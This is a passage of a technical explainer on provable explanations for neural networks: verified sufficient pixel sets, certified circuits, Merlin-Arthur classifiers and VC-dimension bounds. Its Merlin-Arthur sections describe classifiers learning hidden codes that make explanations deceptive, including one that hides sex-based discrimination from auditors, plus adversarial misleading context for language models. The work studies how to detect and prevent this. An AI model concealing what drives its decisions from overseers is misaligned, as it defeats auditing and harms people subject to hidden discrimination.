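*Explaining, Fast and Slow* reduces the computation each query needs by checking a smaller network first. It merges neurons that behave alike and widens the ranges enough to cover the resulting error, so the smaller network's output range always contains the original's. Any set of inputs that is sufficient for the smaller network is therefore sufficient for the original, though the converse can fail. In the paper's three-input example, the third input alone is enough for the original network. But with all three hidden neurons merged, the score ranges are 4 to 28 for class 1 and 17 to 59 for class 2, which overlap, so the proof fails. Separating one neuron again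 narrows the ranges to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, and the proof succeeds. The full method keeps splitting neurons until it finds a proof or a counterexample that also works on the original network.

This reduced run times by 36% to 56%. With a limit of 100 seconds per digit, the method left an average of 204 pixels fixed, compared with 409 for the standard algorithm.

The researchers also tested two popular heuristics, Anchors and SIS, on 100 images from each dataset. Both look for a small set of features that appears, from sampling, to fix the decision. The table shows how often these sets were actually sufficient.

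| Dataset | Anchors | SIS | Proved sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 25% (0.6 s) | 22% (323 s) | 100% (122 s) |
| CIFAR-10 | 3% (1.2 s) | 0% (554 s) | 100% (20 min) |
| GTSRB | 17% (0.1 s) | 6% (95 s) | 100% (2.8 h) |

An insufficient set can still describe typical behaviour well, because a single counterexample anywhere in the ball makes a set fail the test. Anchors is only designed to find sets that work with high probability. But anyone who takes such a set to mean that these pixels alone determine the prediction will usually be wrong. The heuristic can also be slower than the proof, as on the digits, where SIS took more than twice as long.

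Each query differs from the previous one by only one or a few pixels, so De Palma and colleagues saved time by reusing work between queries. To search for a counterexample, they start from the previous near miss and vary only the new pixels. On the traffic-sign network with 100 ReLUs, the average time per image fell from 477 seconds to 30.

The largest network tested was convolutional, with 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million weights. With a limit of 60 seconds per query, standard deletion took about 4 hours per digit and 7 hours per CIFAR-10 photograph. The verifier never found a counterexample, so every pixel in the resulting sets was kept only because a query had timed out.

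The revised method therefore lets undecided pixels continue to vary in later queries, which enlarges the region and makes counterexamples easier to find. It sorts the pixels into three groups: those that can vary safely, those whose variation led to a counterexample, and those left undecided. Keeping the last two groups fixed is provably sufficient. For three digits, which took about 74 minutes each, an average of 457 of the 784 pixels stayed fixed, of which 207 had led to a counterexample and 249 were undecided. Three photographs took about 1.8 hours each. Because a counterexample here also involves the undecided pixels, it doesn't prove that the tested pixel belongs in every sufficient set.

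FAME, a method by Boumazouza and colleagues, tests groups of pixels together instead of one at a time. It uses CROWN to calculate how much of its lead over each rival class the chosen class can lose and still stay ahead, and the most that each feature could reduce that lead. If the total reduction from a group of features is within the limit for every rival, the whole group can vary together. In their illustration, the limits are 10 for one rival and 20 for the other. Three features could reduce the two leads by 2 and 8, 7 and 4, and 3 and 3. FAME frees the third feature first, because it uses the smallest share of any limit, and then the first feature, for total reductions of 5 and 11. Freeing the second feature as well would raise the total for the first rival to 12, so it stays fixed.

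FAME was tested on ResNet-2B, a small residual network for CIFAR-10, with each pixel allowed to change by up to 2/255 of the brightness range. An exact method ran out of time or memory. One round of FAME freed only 5.5 of the 1,024 pixels on average, because the initial bounds were too loose. Repeating the process, with bounds recalculated over a narrower region each time, freed 476 pixels in about 32 minutes. The paper reports 241 for the full procedure, which is puzzling because the additional step should only free more pixels. Either 548 or 783 pixels stayed fixed, depending on which figure is right, so the explanation covered more than half of the image.

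### Certified circuits

A circuit is a part of a network's computation said to produce a given behaviour. The usual way to test a circuit is to replace the activations of everything outside it with zeros or averages, which is called patching, and compare the resulting output with the full network's on some sample inputs. Agreement on those samples doesn't show that they agree on other inputs.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove that a circuit agrees with the full network over whole regions, in one of two senses. Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a tolerance δ of the network's for every input in small balls around chosen examples, with activations outside the circuit held at fixed values. Patching robustness means that the outputs stay within δ of each other on the chosen examples when the outside activations take any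 values that inputs from a given region could produce. Patching robustness addresses a common criticism of patching with zeros, that the network may never produce such activations.

Verifiers normally check one network at a time, so to compare a circuit with the full network, Hadad and colleagues join the full network and a copy of the circuit into a single network. For input robustness, both halves receive the same input, and the verifier must prove that their outputs never differ by more than δ. For patching robustness, the halves receive separate inputs, and the full network's activations replace those outside the circuit in the copy.

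They then ran the deletion algorithm on parts of the network instead of input features. One version checked each deletion on samples, and the other used a verifier. With each version, they built about a hundred circuits per dataset, one for each group of three images. TaxiNet, the fourth dataset, consists of synthetic runway images for guiding taxiing aircraft.

| Dataset | Parts in the network | Sampled circuit: average size | Sampled circuits that held across the region | Certified circuit: average size | Time to certify |
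|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 min |
| MNIST | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 min |
| GTSRB | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 min |
| TaxiNet | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 min |

By construction, all of the certified circuits held throughout the region. Each sampled circuit took less than a second to find, but most failed somewhere in the region. The certified circuits were only slightly larger, so on average the sampled circuits' failures didn't come from leaving out large parts of the mechanism.

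Patching robustness took longer to certify, up to 90 minutes per circuit. Circuits found by patching with zeros or averages held in 33% to 63% of cases. On CIFAR-10, though, the certified circuits contained 65.6 of the 72 filters on average, so proving that they reproduce the full network explains very little.

Minimality is also more complicated for circuits. Fixing an extra input feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, but adding a part to a correct circuit can make it wrong. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + x, which equals x. The last term alone is a correct circuit, but adding only the first term makes it wrong, because the second term isn't there to cancel the first. Starting from the full network, the deletion algorithm can't remove any single term, so it keeps all three, even though the first two could be removed together.

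They distinguish four kinds of minimality, which a network of six parts can illustrate. The parts compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, where ⊕ is exclusive-or, and the network combines them all with ⊕ to output x₂.

- A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one part that it can't lose. The full network qualifies, since it needs its first part, although the part that always outputs 0 is useless.
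- A locally minimal circuit can't lose any single part. The first three parts form one, even though the second and third could go together.
- A subset-minimal circuit can't lose any group of parts. The second and fourth form one, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂.
- A cardinally minimal circuit has the fewest parts possible. The first part alone is one.

The deletion algorithm reaches a subset-minimal circuit if adding parts never breaks the property it checks. Hadad and colleagues prove that adding parts never breaks input and patching robustness together, provided that the patching region includes the input region and that the network could itself produce any mixture of activations from different inputs. The last condition is hard to meet because activations in a real network tend to depend on one another.

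The search for the fewest parts begins by finding small groups of parts whose removal breaks the circuit. Every valid circuit must contain at least one part from each group, so the size of the smallest set that meets this condition is a lower limit on circuit size. On the MNIST network, some of the circuits found by deletion matched this limit, which proves that they were as small as possible.

### What a proof of sufficiency leaves open

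The small ball around the input is the most serious limitation. In the example model, if each feature can change by at most 0.5, the score can't fall below 3 even when all three change. The empty set is therefore sufficient, although the three features completely determine the score. In general, the more robust a decision is within the ball, the less the method reveals about it. Two sets can therefore be compared only if they were computed with the same ε. An ε of 2/255 covers changes too small for most people to see, while moving the camera or changing the lighting can alter every pixel by far more.

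Widening the region to every possible input removes that problem but includes impossible inputs, as SHAP does when it fills in features. A feature could have to stay fixed only because of an impossible applicant, which would make the set larger than necessary. The set would still be valid, because a proof for all inputs also covers the realistic ones. On tabular data, the user can often add a constraint, for example that years of experience can't exceed age minus 15, and exact verifiers accept linear constraints like this one. Nobody knows how to write constraints that define realistic photographs.

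Features that are enough for a decision may not be what a person would recognise as the reason for it. Suppose a in the example stands for being male, and b and c for income and savings. The bank can truthfully report that income and savings were enough, without mentioning that being male would have been enough by itself. Both statements can be proved, and whoever chooses the deletion order chooses which one the algorithm finds. An auditor who suspects this can check whether {a} is sufficient with a single verifier query. More generally, the person receiving the explanation should choose the order or ask for several minimal sets.

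People can rarely recognise a set of several hundred pixels as a reason for a decision. De Palma and colleagues concede that one of their sets was "too large to be meaningful", but say the pixels with counterexamples were more informative because they showed how the digit could turn into another one. Boumazouza and colleagues argue that once a proof guarantees sufficiency, size is the only measure left for comparing explanations. This seems to overrate size, because a small set of scattered pixels may mean no more to a person than a large one. The pixels left free are often more useful. If they include the whole background of a photograph, the proof shows that the background can vary by up to ε without affecting the decision, which a heat map cannot establish.

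Another objection is that a standard sufficient set has to protect the decision against every other class, so the closest rival largely determines which features it contains, even when a different mistake would be more dangerous. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the closest rival to a stop sign is "no passing", but the dangerous confusion would be with "60 km/h". Their method lets the user name the dangerous class. It ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two classes, then proves that a group of the highest-ranked pixels can vary by ε without "60 km/h" scoring above "stop". This guarantee is more relevant, but it is narrower because it assumes that the other pixels stay the same and doesn't rule out a third class.

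These proofs don't show that the decision is correct, because a network that misclassifies a 7 as a 1 also has sufficient sets for that decision.

### The largest networks

The network with 17.2 million weights is the largest in these studies, and De Palma and colleagues proved sufficiency for it but not minimality. They report that earlier methods could compute provably minimal sets only for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs. On digits, their method took an average of 21 seconds for a network with 20 ReLUs, 48 seconds for one with 100, 10 minutes for one with about 25,000 and 74 minutes for the one with 230,000, although ε also varied between these tests. The two largest networks were specially trained to make their robustness easier to prove, so an ordinary network of the same size would probably be harder. For circuits, the largest example is the CIFAR-10 network with 72 filters.

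The largest language model that Gema and colleagues tested has about 93,000 times as many weights as this image network. Its size is one obstacle, and another is that text consists of separate words and doesn't vary continuously as brightness does. Verifiers now handle some image networks with millions of weights, but Hadad and colleagues list transformers, the architecture behind language models, among the major remaining challenges.

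## Training a classifier whose explanations carry an information bound

A Merlin-Arthur classifier explains each decision with a few features of the input, and a theorem gives a lower bound on how informative those features are on average. Wäldchen and colleagues developed the method as an alternative to proofs by network verifiers, which take too long on large networks. Their theorem uses error rates that can be estimated from held-out data, so it applies to networks of any size. However, it also contains two quantities that are usually unknown, and it covers only classifiers trained this way, so a bank can't apply it to a network it already uses.

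### The three players

Arthur is a neural network that classifies an input from a small part of it, such as 50 pixels of an image or one column of a loan application. Two other programs, Merlin and Morgana, have access to the whole input, and one of them selects that part. Merlin searches for features that lead Arthur to the true class, while Morgana searches for features that lead it to a wrong one. Arthur isn't told which program made the selection, and it can output "don't know". After training, only Merlin and Arthur remain in use, and Merlin's selection is the explanation. The names come from complexity theory, where Merlin is a powerful but untrusted prover that tries to convince Arthur, a verifier with limited computing power.

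Arthur receives only the selected features, so it must base its decision on them. No heuristic explanation method can guarantee this. But Merlin selects the features after seeing the whole input, so the selection itself can carry information.

### Why accuracy alone proves nothing

Suppose half of a set of photographs show boats and half show islands, and every photograph contains both sea and sky, so a patch of sea doesn't help to tell the classes apart. If Merlin and Arthur train without Morgana, they can develop a private code in which Merlin selects sea for every boat and sky for every island. Arthur then classifies every photograph correctly. According to Turan, a patch of sea among Merlin's selections means a boat with probability 1, which is one bit of information. In the original photographs, the probability is 0.5 and the patch carries no information.

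Training can produce such a code without anyone planning it, because it rewards anything that makes Arthur more accurate. Wäldchen and colleagues observed this effect on images of five handwritten digits. Without Morgana, Arthur's error stayed low even when Merlin could show so few pixels that the pixels themselves carried little information about the digit.

Morgana can use the code to make Arthur answer wrongly. Given a boat, it shows Arthur the sky, and Arthur answers "island". Arthur can avoid this by answering "don't know" to both sea and sky, but then Merlin no longer gains anything by selecting them. Merlin has to find something that only boats have, such as a hull, which Morgana can't find in a photograph of an island. In the digit experiment, adding Morgana removed the measurable private code, and the error rose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

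### Completeness, soundness and precision

The game has two error rates. The completeness error ε_c is the share of inputs for which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and the soundness error ε_s is the share for which Morgana gets a wrong one. An answer of "don't know" counts toward ε_c but not ε_s. Each error rate is calculated separately for the two classes, and the higher value is used.

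Both rates are necessary. The sea-and-sky code has perfect completeness but no soundness, and the reverse is true of a classifier that always answers "don't know".

The quantity of interest is the precision of the feature that Merlin selects for an input. This is the probability that another input, drawn at random from those that contain the feature, belongs to the same class as the first. It is 0.5 for a patch of sea and 1 for a hull that appears only on boats. Average precision is the mean of this probability over all inputs.

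Precision is hard to measure directly, because a feature large enough to identify the class usually occurs in only one image of a dataset. A generative model could fill in the rest of the image in many ways, but it may share the classifier's biases. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a generator trained on horse photographs that carry a source tag. It may add the tag whenever the visible part of an image shows a horse, which would hide the fact that the classifier relies only on the tag. The game instead replaces precision with two error rates that can be measured on a test set.

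### The min-max theorem

Fix the way Merlin selects features. For a given Arthur, count the inputs on which Merlin fails or the best possible Morgana succeeds. Let ε_M be the smallest share of such inputs that any Arthur could achieve:

ε_M = min over Arthur, max over Morgana, of P(Merlin fails or Morgana succeeds)

By the min-max theorem, we can remove at most a share ε_M of the inputs so that every feature Merlin selects for the remaining inputs has a precision of 1 among them.

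The proof removes every input on which the best Arthur fails. Among the remaining inputs, no feature that Merlin selects for a boat can also occur in an island. If one did, Morgana could show it for the island, and Arthur would answer wrongly because he accepts that feature as evidence of a boat. The island would then already have been removed as a failure.

The removed inputs can greatly affect precision, as an artificial dataset of 14 images shows. In the first class, six images contain one fish each, all different, and a seventh contains six different fruits. In the second class, six images contain one of those fruits each, and a seventh contains all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever the image contains one, and Arthur accepts them as evidence. This fails only on the two six-object images, so ε_M is 1/7. But each fish occurs once in each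 class, so its precision is 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Without the two six-object images, every fish would identify its class perfectly.

With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six, completeness and soundness would both be 99%, and the features would still be worthless.

### The main bound

Asymmetric feature correlation, written κ, measures how far a dataset allows this. Consider any set of features, such as all the fish, and look only at the images that contain at least one of them. For a single feature, calculate

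share of these images with the feature in the other class ÷ share of these images with the feature in its own class

For a fish, the other class has one such image, which contains every fish, so the share is 1. The fish's own class has six such images and only one contains this fish, so the share is 1/6 and the ratio is 6. We get κ by averaging this ratio over the images of the feature's own class, using the feature with the highest ratio in each image, and then taking the largest average for any set of features and either class, which is 6 here.

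The theorem also has to allow for an imperfect Morgana, since nobody can search all subsets of a large image. Merlin convinces Arthur that an image shows a boat by showing him certain features, and some images of islands may contain one of these features too. For the boat class, Morgana's success rate on those islands is divided by Merlin's success rate on the boats that contain such a feature. The relative success rate α is the lower of this ratio and the corresponding ratio for the island class. If Morgana does as well as Merlin, α is 1.

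The last quantity is the class imbalance B, the size of the larger class divided by that of the smaller. The main theorem is then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

This argument assumes classes of equal size. At least a share 1 − ε_c of boats contain a feature that convinces Arthur. Few islands can contain one, because otherwise Morgana would find it often enough to exceed ε_s. As a group, the convincing features therefore point to the wrong class with odds of at most ε_s/(α(1 − ε_c)). Individual features can be worse than the group by a factor of up to κ. Multiplying the odds by κ and converting them to a probability gives the fraction in the formula. The separate ε_c covers inputs on which Merlin fails, where his features might be useless.

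Precision also limits mutual information, which is the amount by which knowing the feature reduces uncertainty about the class:

average information ≥ H(class) − H_b(average precision)

H(class) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the feature, which is one bit for two equally common classes. H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty about whether an event with probability p occurs.

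For a classifier with ε_c = 0.05, ε_s = 0.02 and α = B = 1, Merlin convinces Arthur at least 95% of the time, and Morgana misleads Arthur at most 2% of the time.

| κ | Average precision is at least | Average information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 50 | 0.44 | 0 bits |

The bound in the last row is vacuous, since a feature unrelated to the class already has a precision of 0.5. It guarantees no information, because the true precision could be 0.5, where the information is zero. Putting 0.44 into the information formula would wrongly give a slightly positive number. With these error rates, the bound becomes vacuous once κ reaches about 39. To guarantee a precision of 0.9 with κ = 50, the soundness error would have to fall from 2% to 0.1%.

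Halving α has the same effect as doubling κ. Unequal classes also weaken the bound. If 80% of inputs belong to one class and κ is 10, precision is at least 0.75, but H_b(0.75) is 0.81 bits, which exceeds the class's entropy of 0.72 bits, so the information bound is vacuous. With 10,000 test inputs in each class, sampling error adds about 1.5 percentage points to each error rate at 95% confidence, which lowers the precision bound for κ = 10 and equal classes from 0.78 to 0.66.

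These figures are all averages. When average precision is 0.93, the theorem guarantees a precision of 0.8 or more for only about 65% of inputs. So a customer who asks about one refusal gets a feature that is probably informative but not proved to be.

### Digits and census records

Wäldchen and colleagues compared the bound with measured precision on two pairs of handwritten digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. Digits are simple enough for a small group of pixels to recur. One feature selected for a 4 occurred in 13 images, all of them 4s. They treated κ and α as small constants and found that the bound was tight when Merlin could show many pixels but dropped sharply when it could show only a few. One reason is that the bound depends on the class with the worse result, and Arthur tended to give up on classifying one of the digits when it saw very few pixels.

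The bound never exceeded the measured precision, which is consistent with a small κ on these digits but is weak evidence about any other dataset.

Their experiment on census records is closer to the bank's problem. They trained a classifier to accept only men, as a stand-in for an employer who discriminates by sex, and gave Merlin an incentive not to show the column for sex. Merlin could show one column per person, and the researchers had removed the columns for marital status and relationship, which nearly reveal a person's sex.

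Without a soundness requirement, the discrimination succeeded and stayed hidden. Merlin showed education for men and weekly working hours for women, as in the sea-and-sky code. When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed the column for sex again. A stronger incentive to hide that column stopped Merlin from showing it, but completeness fell to 45%, close to chance, so the classifier no longer discriminated. Under the same kind of pressure, ordinary networks kept more than 98% accuracy while six common heuristic methods failed to highlight sex.

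This result is encouraging but mostly experimental, because 90% soundness guarantees little here. With 11 columns and one shown at a time, κ could in principle be as high as 11. Even with perfect completeness, the theorem would then guarantee a precision of only 0.48. The result also benefited from the limit of one column. An ordinary network without access to the sex column still predicted sex with 75% accuracy, mainly from education and working hours. If Merlin could show both of those columns together, it could probably discriminate to some extent using features that are informative.

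### Whether anyone can check κ

The only general limit on κ is the number of selections Merlin could make from one input. If he must select a square patch of a fixed size, an image of a digit has up to about 784 of them, one for each position. With the error rates in the table above, κ = 784 guarantees a precision of at least 0.01. If Merlin can choose any subset of pixels, the number of selections grows exponentially with the size of the image.

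Small tables are an exception because κ and α can be bounded without assumptions. If a loan application has 11 columns and Merlin shows one, κ is at most 11. Morgana can try all 11 columns, so α is at least 1. With ε_c = 0.05 and ε_s = 0.02, precision is then at least 0.76 for balanced classes. But one column rarely decides a loan, so 95% completeness is unlikely. If Merlin shows three columns, there are 165 possible selections, and the bound on precision falls to 0.17.

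The argument for ignoring κ on richer data is that it may be too hard to exploit. The trick is obvious in the fish-and-fruit dataset, but in a large dataset a dishonest Merlin and Arthur would have to search for a set of features that works the same way. Wäldchen (2023) proved in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* that this search is NP-hard, so no fast method solves every case unless P = NP.

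The proof builds a dataset from a known hard problem, which is to find the k points in a network of points and lines that have the most lines between them. Each point becomes an input outside the class. Each line becomes two inputs inside the class, and Merlin can show either of two features for them. The honest feature occurs only in those two inputs. The deceptive one also occurs in the two outside inputs at the ends of the line, so its precision is 1/2. Arthur has to accept every feature Merlin uses, and the soundness requirement limits the deceptive ones to k outside inputs in total. Using as many deceptive features as possible therefore means finding the k points with the most lines between them.

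Wäldchen also showed that, if a further unproved conjecture holds, no fast method can always get within a factor of about m^(1/8) of the most deceptive selection, where m is the number of possible features. But this factor grows slowly with m. It is about 5.6 for a million features, so the result does not rule out a fast method that always achieves a sixth of the greatest possible deception.

These are also worst-case results, and Wäldchen cautions that they "do not yet imply that deceptive certificate selection cannot happen". Some datasets may be easy to exploit. A bank that designs its own input columns might build in the correlation instead of having to search for it. The hardness result makes accidental deception less likely, but a guarantee still needs a value for κ.

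### The auditor's adversary

Wäldchen and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require high completeness and soundness from commercial classifiers, using the company's past decisions as the correct answers. The auditor would use a separate Morgana to try to mislead Arthur. This is an advantage over heuristic explanations, because the auditor doesn't have to trust the company's account. But the result depends on α. A weak Morgana finds few misleading features, which makes soundness look better than it is.

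Matching the company's computing power may not be enough. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which every image in one class has exactly k non-zero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed sum s. For each such image, the other class has one that contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero pixels. Merlin shows all k non-zero pixels for the first class and any k + 1 non-zero pixels for the second. Arthur checks the sum or the count and is always right. The k pixels carry no information about the class, because they occur in one image of each class. To exploit this, Morgana would have to find k pixels that add up to s among many others, which is NP-hard, while Merlin only has to select non-zero pixels. So α can be close to zero even when Morgana uses the better algorithm.

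Natural data probably rarely have this structure. Still, an auditor could reasonably give Morgana much more computing time than Merlin had and check whether soundness keeps falling. If it does, the measured value is too optimistic. If it levels off, the auditor has some evidence about α but no proof.

### Informative features can still be stand-ins

Morgana removes private codes but not correlations that exist in the data. When Wäldchen and colleagues put the marital status and relationship columns back into the census records, the classifier discriminated with 71% completeness while hiding sex and meeting the soundness requirement. It relied mostly on the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife". The theorem held because that column is informative about sex. A person still has to look at the explanation and decide whether using the column is acceptable.

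The same applies to correlations that exist only in the test data. If nearly all photographs of water in a collection contain boats, water indicates a boat with high precision there but not elsewhere. Wäldchen and colleagues prove a version of the theorem for this case, in which each selected feature is usually either informative in the real world or misrepresented in the dataset. A strange-looking explanation is therefore a useful clue to a fault in the data.

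The theorem also assumes that there are two classes and that each input has exactly one correct class. Loan repayment doesn't meet the second condition, because one applicant may repay while another with an identical record defaults. The bank's past decisions come closer to meeting it.

### Larger images

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to many classes and larger images. Here, Merlin and Morgana select concepts instead of pixels. For photographs, the concepts are 10,000 common words and phrases, and an existing image-and-text model scores how well each one fits the image. Merlin shows Arthur 32 of the scores. The other datasets in the table are CLEVR-Hans3, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple objects, and COCOLogic, which contains photographs whose classes are defined by logical rules.

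| Dataset | Ordinary network: accuracy | Pixels: completeness / soundness | Concepts: completeness / soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-Hans3 (3 classes) | 97.9% | 96.6% / 99.99% | 98.9% / 100% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 81.5% | 15.3% / 96.3% | 83.3% / 99.99% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.0% | 35.1% / 99.7% | 67.0% / 99.9% |
| COCOLogic | 65.8% | 42.6% / 97.7% | 75.4% / 97.9% |

The pixel version keeps its high soundness on photographs but seldom recognises anything. The concept version is a practical classifier, though its advantage over the ordinary networks is partly due to the image-and-text model. The same kind of classifier reached 86.0% on CIFAR-100, 77.1% on ImageNet and 81.4% on COCOLogic when it had access to all the concept scores, so limiting Arthur to 32 concepts lowered the results by 3 to 10 percentage points.

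Turan and colleagues don't calculate a precision bound for any of these datasets. They state that κ and α "cannot in general be estimated from data" and use the theory to motivate the design. They apply the two-class theorem by comparing each class with all the others. For a typical ImageNet class, the completeness error of about 33% keeps the precision bound at 0.67 or below, whatever κ is. A feature with no information would have an average precision of about 0.998, because nearly all images lie outside any one class. The bound is therefore vacuous on ImageNet, even though soundness is 99.9%.

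The result on CLEVR-Hans3 looks better. If the soundness error were exactly zero, κ would drop out of the formula and precision would be at least about 0.99. But a finite test can't show that the error is exactly zero, and a large κ multiplies whatever error remains. Turan and colleagues suggest that κ is at most the number of active concepts. That seems to be right only if Merlin shows one concept at a time, because the underlying result is based on the number of possible selections. There are about 3.3 trillion ways to choose 12 of the 64 entries used for these scenes.

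They also tested whether the game prevents a classifier from using accidental patterns. In one version of CLEVR-Hans3, irrelevant attributes such as the colour grey went with particular classes during training but not in the final test. The game helped only when some training images lacked the pattern. When every training image had it, the concept version lost 5.2 percentage points between validation and test, compared with 3.7 for a similar network trained without the game. When 1% of the images lacked it, the concept version lost 2.3 points and the other network lost 4.3.

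### Language models and related games

*Bounding Hallucinations* (Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to language models that answer questions from retrieved documents. Merlin supplies helpful evidence and Morgana inserts misleading context. Arthur, the language model, learns to answer without knowing where its context came from. Parcalabescu, one of the researchers, explains the purpose with a system that gets nine out of ten answers right but doesn't mark the wrong one, so a person has to check all ten. The method is meant to show whether the model used the document, and to train models that do.

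The unknown quantities will probably cause at least as much trouble for text. If Merlin can select any three sentences from a 50-sentence document, there are 19,600 possible selections, and the limit on κ that comes from counting them is far too high to be useful. Even a proof that an answer depends on a document would not show that the document is correct.

Chang and colleagues proposed a classifier with one helpful and one adversarial selector in 2019. Anil and colleagues introduced a wider family of methods, called prover-verifier games, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021). They trained a verifier together with an untrusted prover and studied when training leads to a verifier that accepts only valid evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues point out that this analysis assumes a perfect strategy exists, which is often false when the evidence has to be short.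 Their own theorem applies to whatever error rates the players have reached.

Other games in the family aim at correct answers instead of informative explanations. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit and colleagues (2024) train models to prove to a verifier that an output is correct. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2025) compares several protocols, including on a task where language models check code.

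Small changes to the rules can remove the information bound. One such change is a debate, in which Arthur sees Merlin's and Morgana's selections together. Wäldchen and colleagues describe a dataset of number pairs in which (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on belong to one class and (3, 2), (5, 4) and so on to the other. Apart from the ends of the list, each number occurs once in each class, so a single number gives no information about the class. Merlin always shows the smaller number of a pair, and Arthur chooses the pair with the largest sum that fits everything shown. For (3, 4), Merlin shows 3, which fits (3, 2) and (3, 4), and Arthur correctly chooses (3, 4). If Morgana adds the 4, only (3, 4) fits, so Arthur is still right. In the Merlin-Arthur game, Arthur judges each selection separately, so Morgana can show the 4 alone. The 4 also fits (5, 4), which has a larger sum, so Arthur chooses the wrong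 class.

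## Computing a VC-dimension bound for a real network

Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis used the VC dimension, the largest number of points that an architecture can label in every possible way, to bound the generalisation gap without held-out data. Their bound applies to every classifier and can be calculated from the architecture and the number of training examples. It is usable for simple models, but it is vacuous for a small image classifier with 1.7 million weights, because it allows a gap of several thousand per cent.

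### Points and lines

There are 2³ = 8 ways to label three points in the plane + or −. If the points don't lie on one line, then for each labelling some straight line separates the + points from the − points. Straight lines therefore shatter these three points, which means they can produce every labelling.

Lines can't shatter any set of four points. If one of the four lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate it from them. If the four form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. The VC dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore 3. Lines can't shatter three points in a row, but the definition requires only one set of three that they can shatter.

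A linear rule with k inputs has a VC dimension of k + 1. If a bank scores loan applications by a weighted sum of 11 inputs, its rule has a VC dimension of 12.

### From labellings to a bound

Hoeffding's inequality covers one function, fixed before anyone draws the sample. Suppose that training can choose among M functions instead. As when comparing several models on one held-out set, we can divide the acceptable risk δ equally among them, so that each gets δ/M. With probability at least 1 − δ, all M functions then satisfy

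true error ≤ training error + √( ln(M/δ) / (2n) )

and so does the one that training picks. Adding up the risks in this way is called a union bound. It is cheap, because M only appears inside a logarithm. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, going from one function to a million raises the margin from 1.2 to 2.9 percentage points.

The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) shows where this stops working. Suppose we want to predict from a student's ID number whether their birthday falls on an even or an odd day. With 2n students there are 2²ⁿ possible functions, and for any sample of n students, one of them fits perfectly. Its predictions for the other students are no better than guesses, so its true error is at least 25% on average. The formula gives a margin of at least √(ln 2), or 83 percentage points, which is correct but too large to be of much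 use.

The weights of a neural network can vary continuously, so M is infinite. The way out is to count labellings instead of functions. Two functions that give the same labels to all the training examples have the same training error, so the data can't favour one over the other. The true error still depends on inputs outside the sample, and the proof handles these with an imaginary second sample of n examples, the ghost sample:

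1. If a function's true error exceeds its training error by ε, its error on the ghost sample will probably exceed its training error by at least ε/2.
2. Drawing two samples of n examples is equivalent to drawing 2n examples and splitting them at random. Only the labellings of these 2n points matter, and there are finitely many.
3. For any one labelling, the chance that a random split produces a difference of ε/2 or more is at most exp(−nε²/8).
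4. A union bound adds up these chances over all the labellings.

If m is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on 2n points, the result is

gap ≤ √( 8 ln(2m/δ) / n )

If a class can produce all 2²ⁿ labellings, its bound is at least 333%, however large n is. Once the number of points exceeds the VC dimension d, the number of labellings no longer doubles with each new point. Sauer's lemma limits it to roughly the d-th power of the number of points. For example, by the lemma, lines can produce at most 166,751 of the about 10³⁰ labellings of 100 points in the plane. Replacing m with (2n)^d + 1 gives the textbook's final bound.

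For the bank's linear rule with 11 inputs and a million past applicants, the bound is 3.8 percentage points at 95% confidence. This guarantee holds whichever weights the bank chooses. A test on 10,000 fresh applicants is more precise, giving 1.2 points when it, like the VC bound, only limits how high the true error can be.

More careful proofs remove the logarithm and leave a gap of order √(d/n). Equivalently, *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes* (2026) states that coming within ε of the best function in an ordinary class takes (d + log(1/δ))/ε² examples, up to a constant factor, and that no method can use fewer for every data source.

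### The calculation for a network

Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) that a ReLU network with W weights and L layers has a VC dimension of at most about WL log W. Their proof fixes the examples and lets the weights vary. Each ReLU is either on or off for each example, and as long as none switches, the output is a polynomial in the weights. Known theorems limit how many combinations of signs a set of polynomials can take, which limits how many ways the network can label the examples.

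They also constructed networks whose VC dimension is about WL log(W/L), which is nearly as high. These networks store many labels in the binary digits of a single weight. For example, the binary weight 0.1011 stores the labels 1, 0, 1 and 1, and later layers extract the digit that corresponds to the input. A network can therefore store more labels than it has weights, and a deeper one can extract more digits.

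For an actual network, it is better to use the explicit version of their upper bound:

d ≤ L + S log₂( 4eK log₂(2eK) )

S is the sum, over all layers, of the number of weights up to and including that layer. K is the sum of the number of units in each layer multiplied by the layer's position. Consider a binary classifier that takes 28 × 28 colour images and has three hidden layers of 512 ReLUs and one output. It has about 1.73 million weights. S is 6,132,737 and K is 512 + 1,024 + 1,536 + 4 = 3,076, so the VC dimension is at most 116 million. The rule of thumb WL log₂W gives 143 million.

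The table shows how many examples √(d/n) requires for a gap of 5 percentage points, if we ignore constants.

| Model | VC dimension | Examples for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
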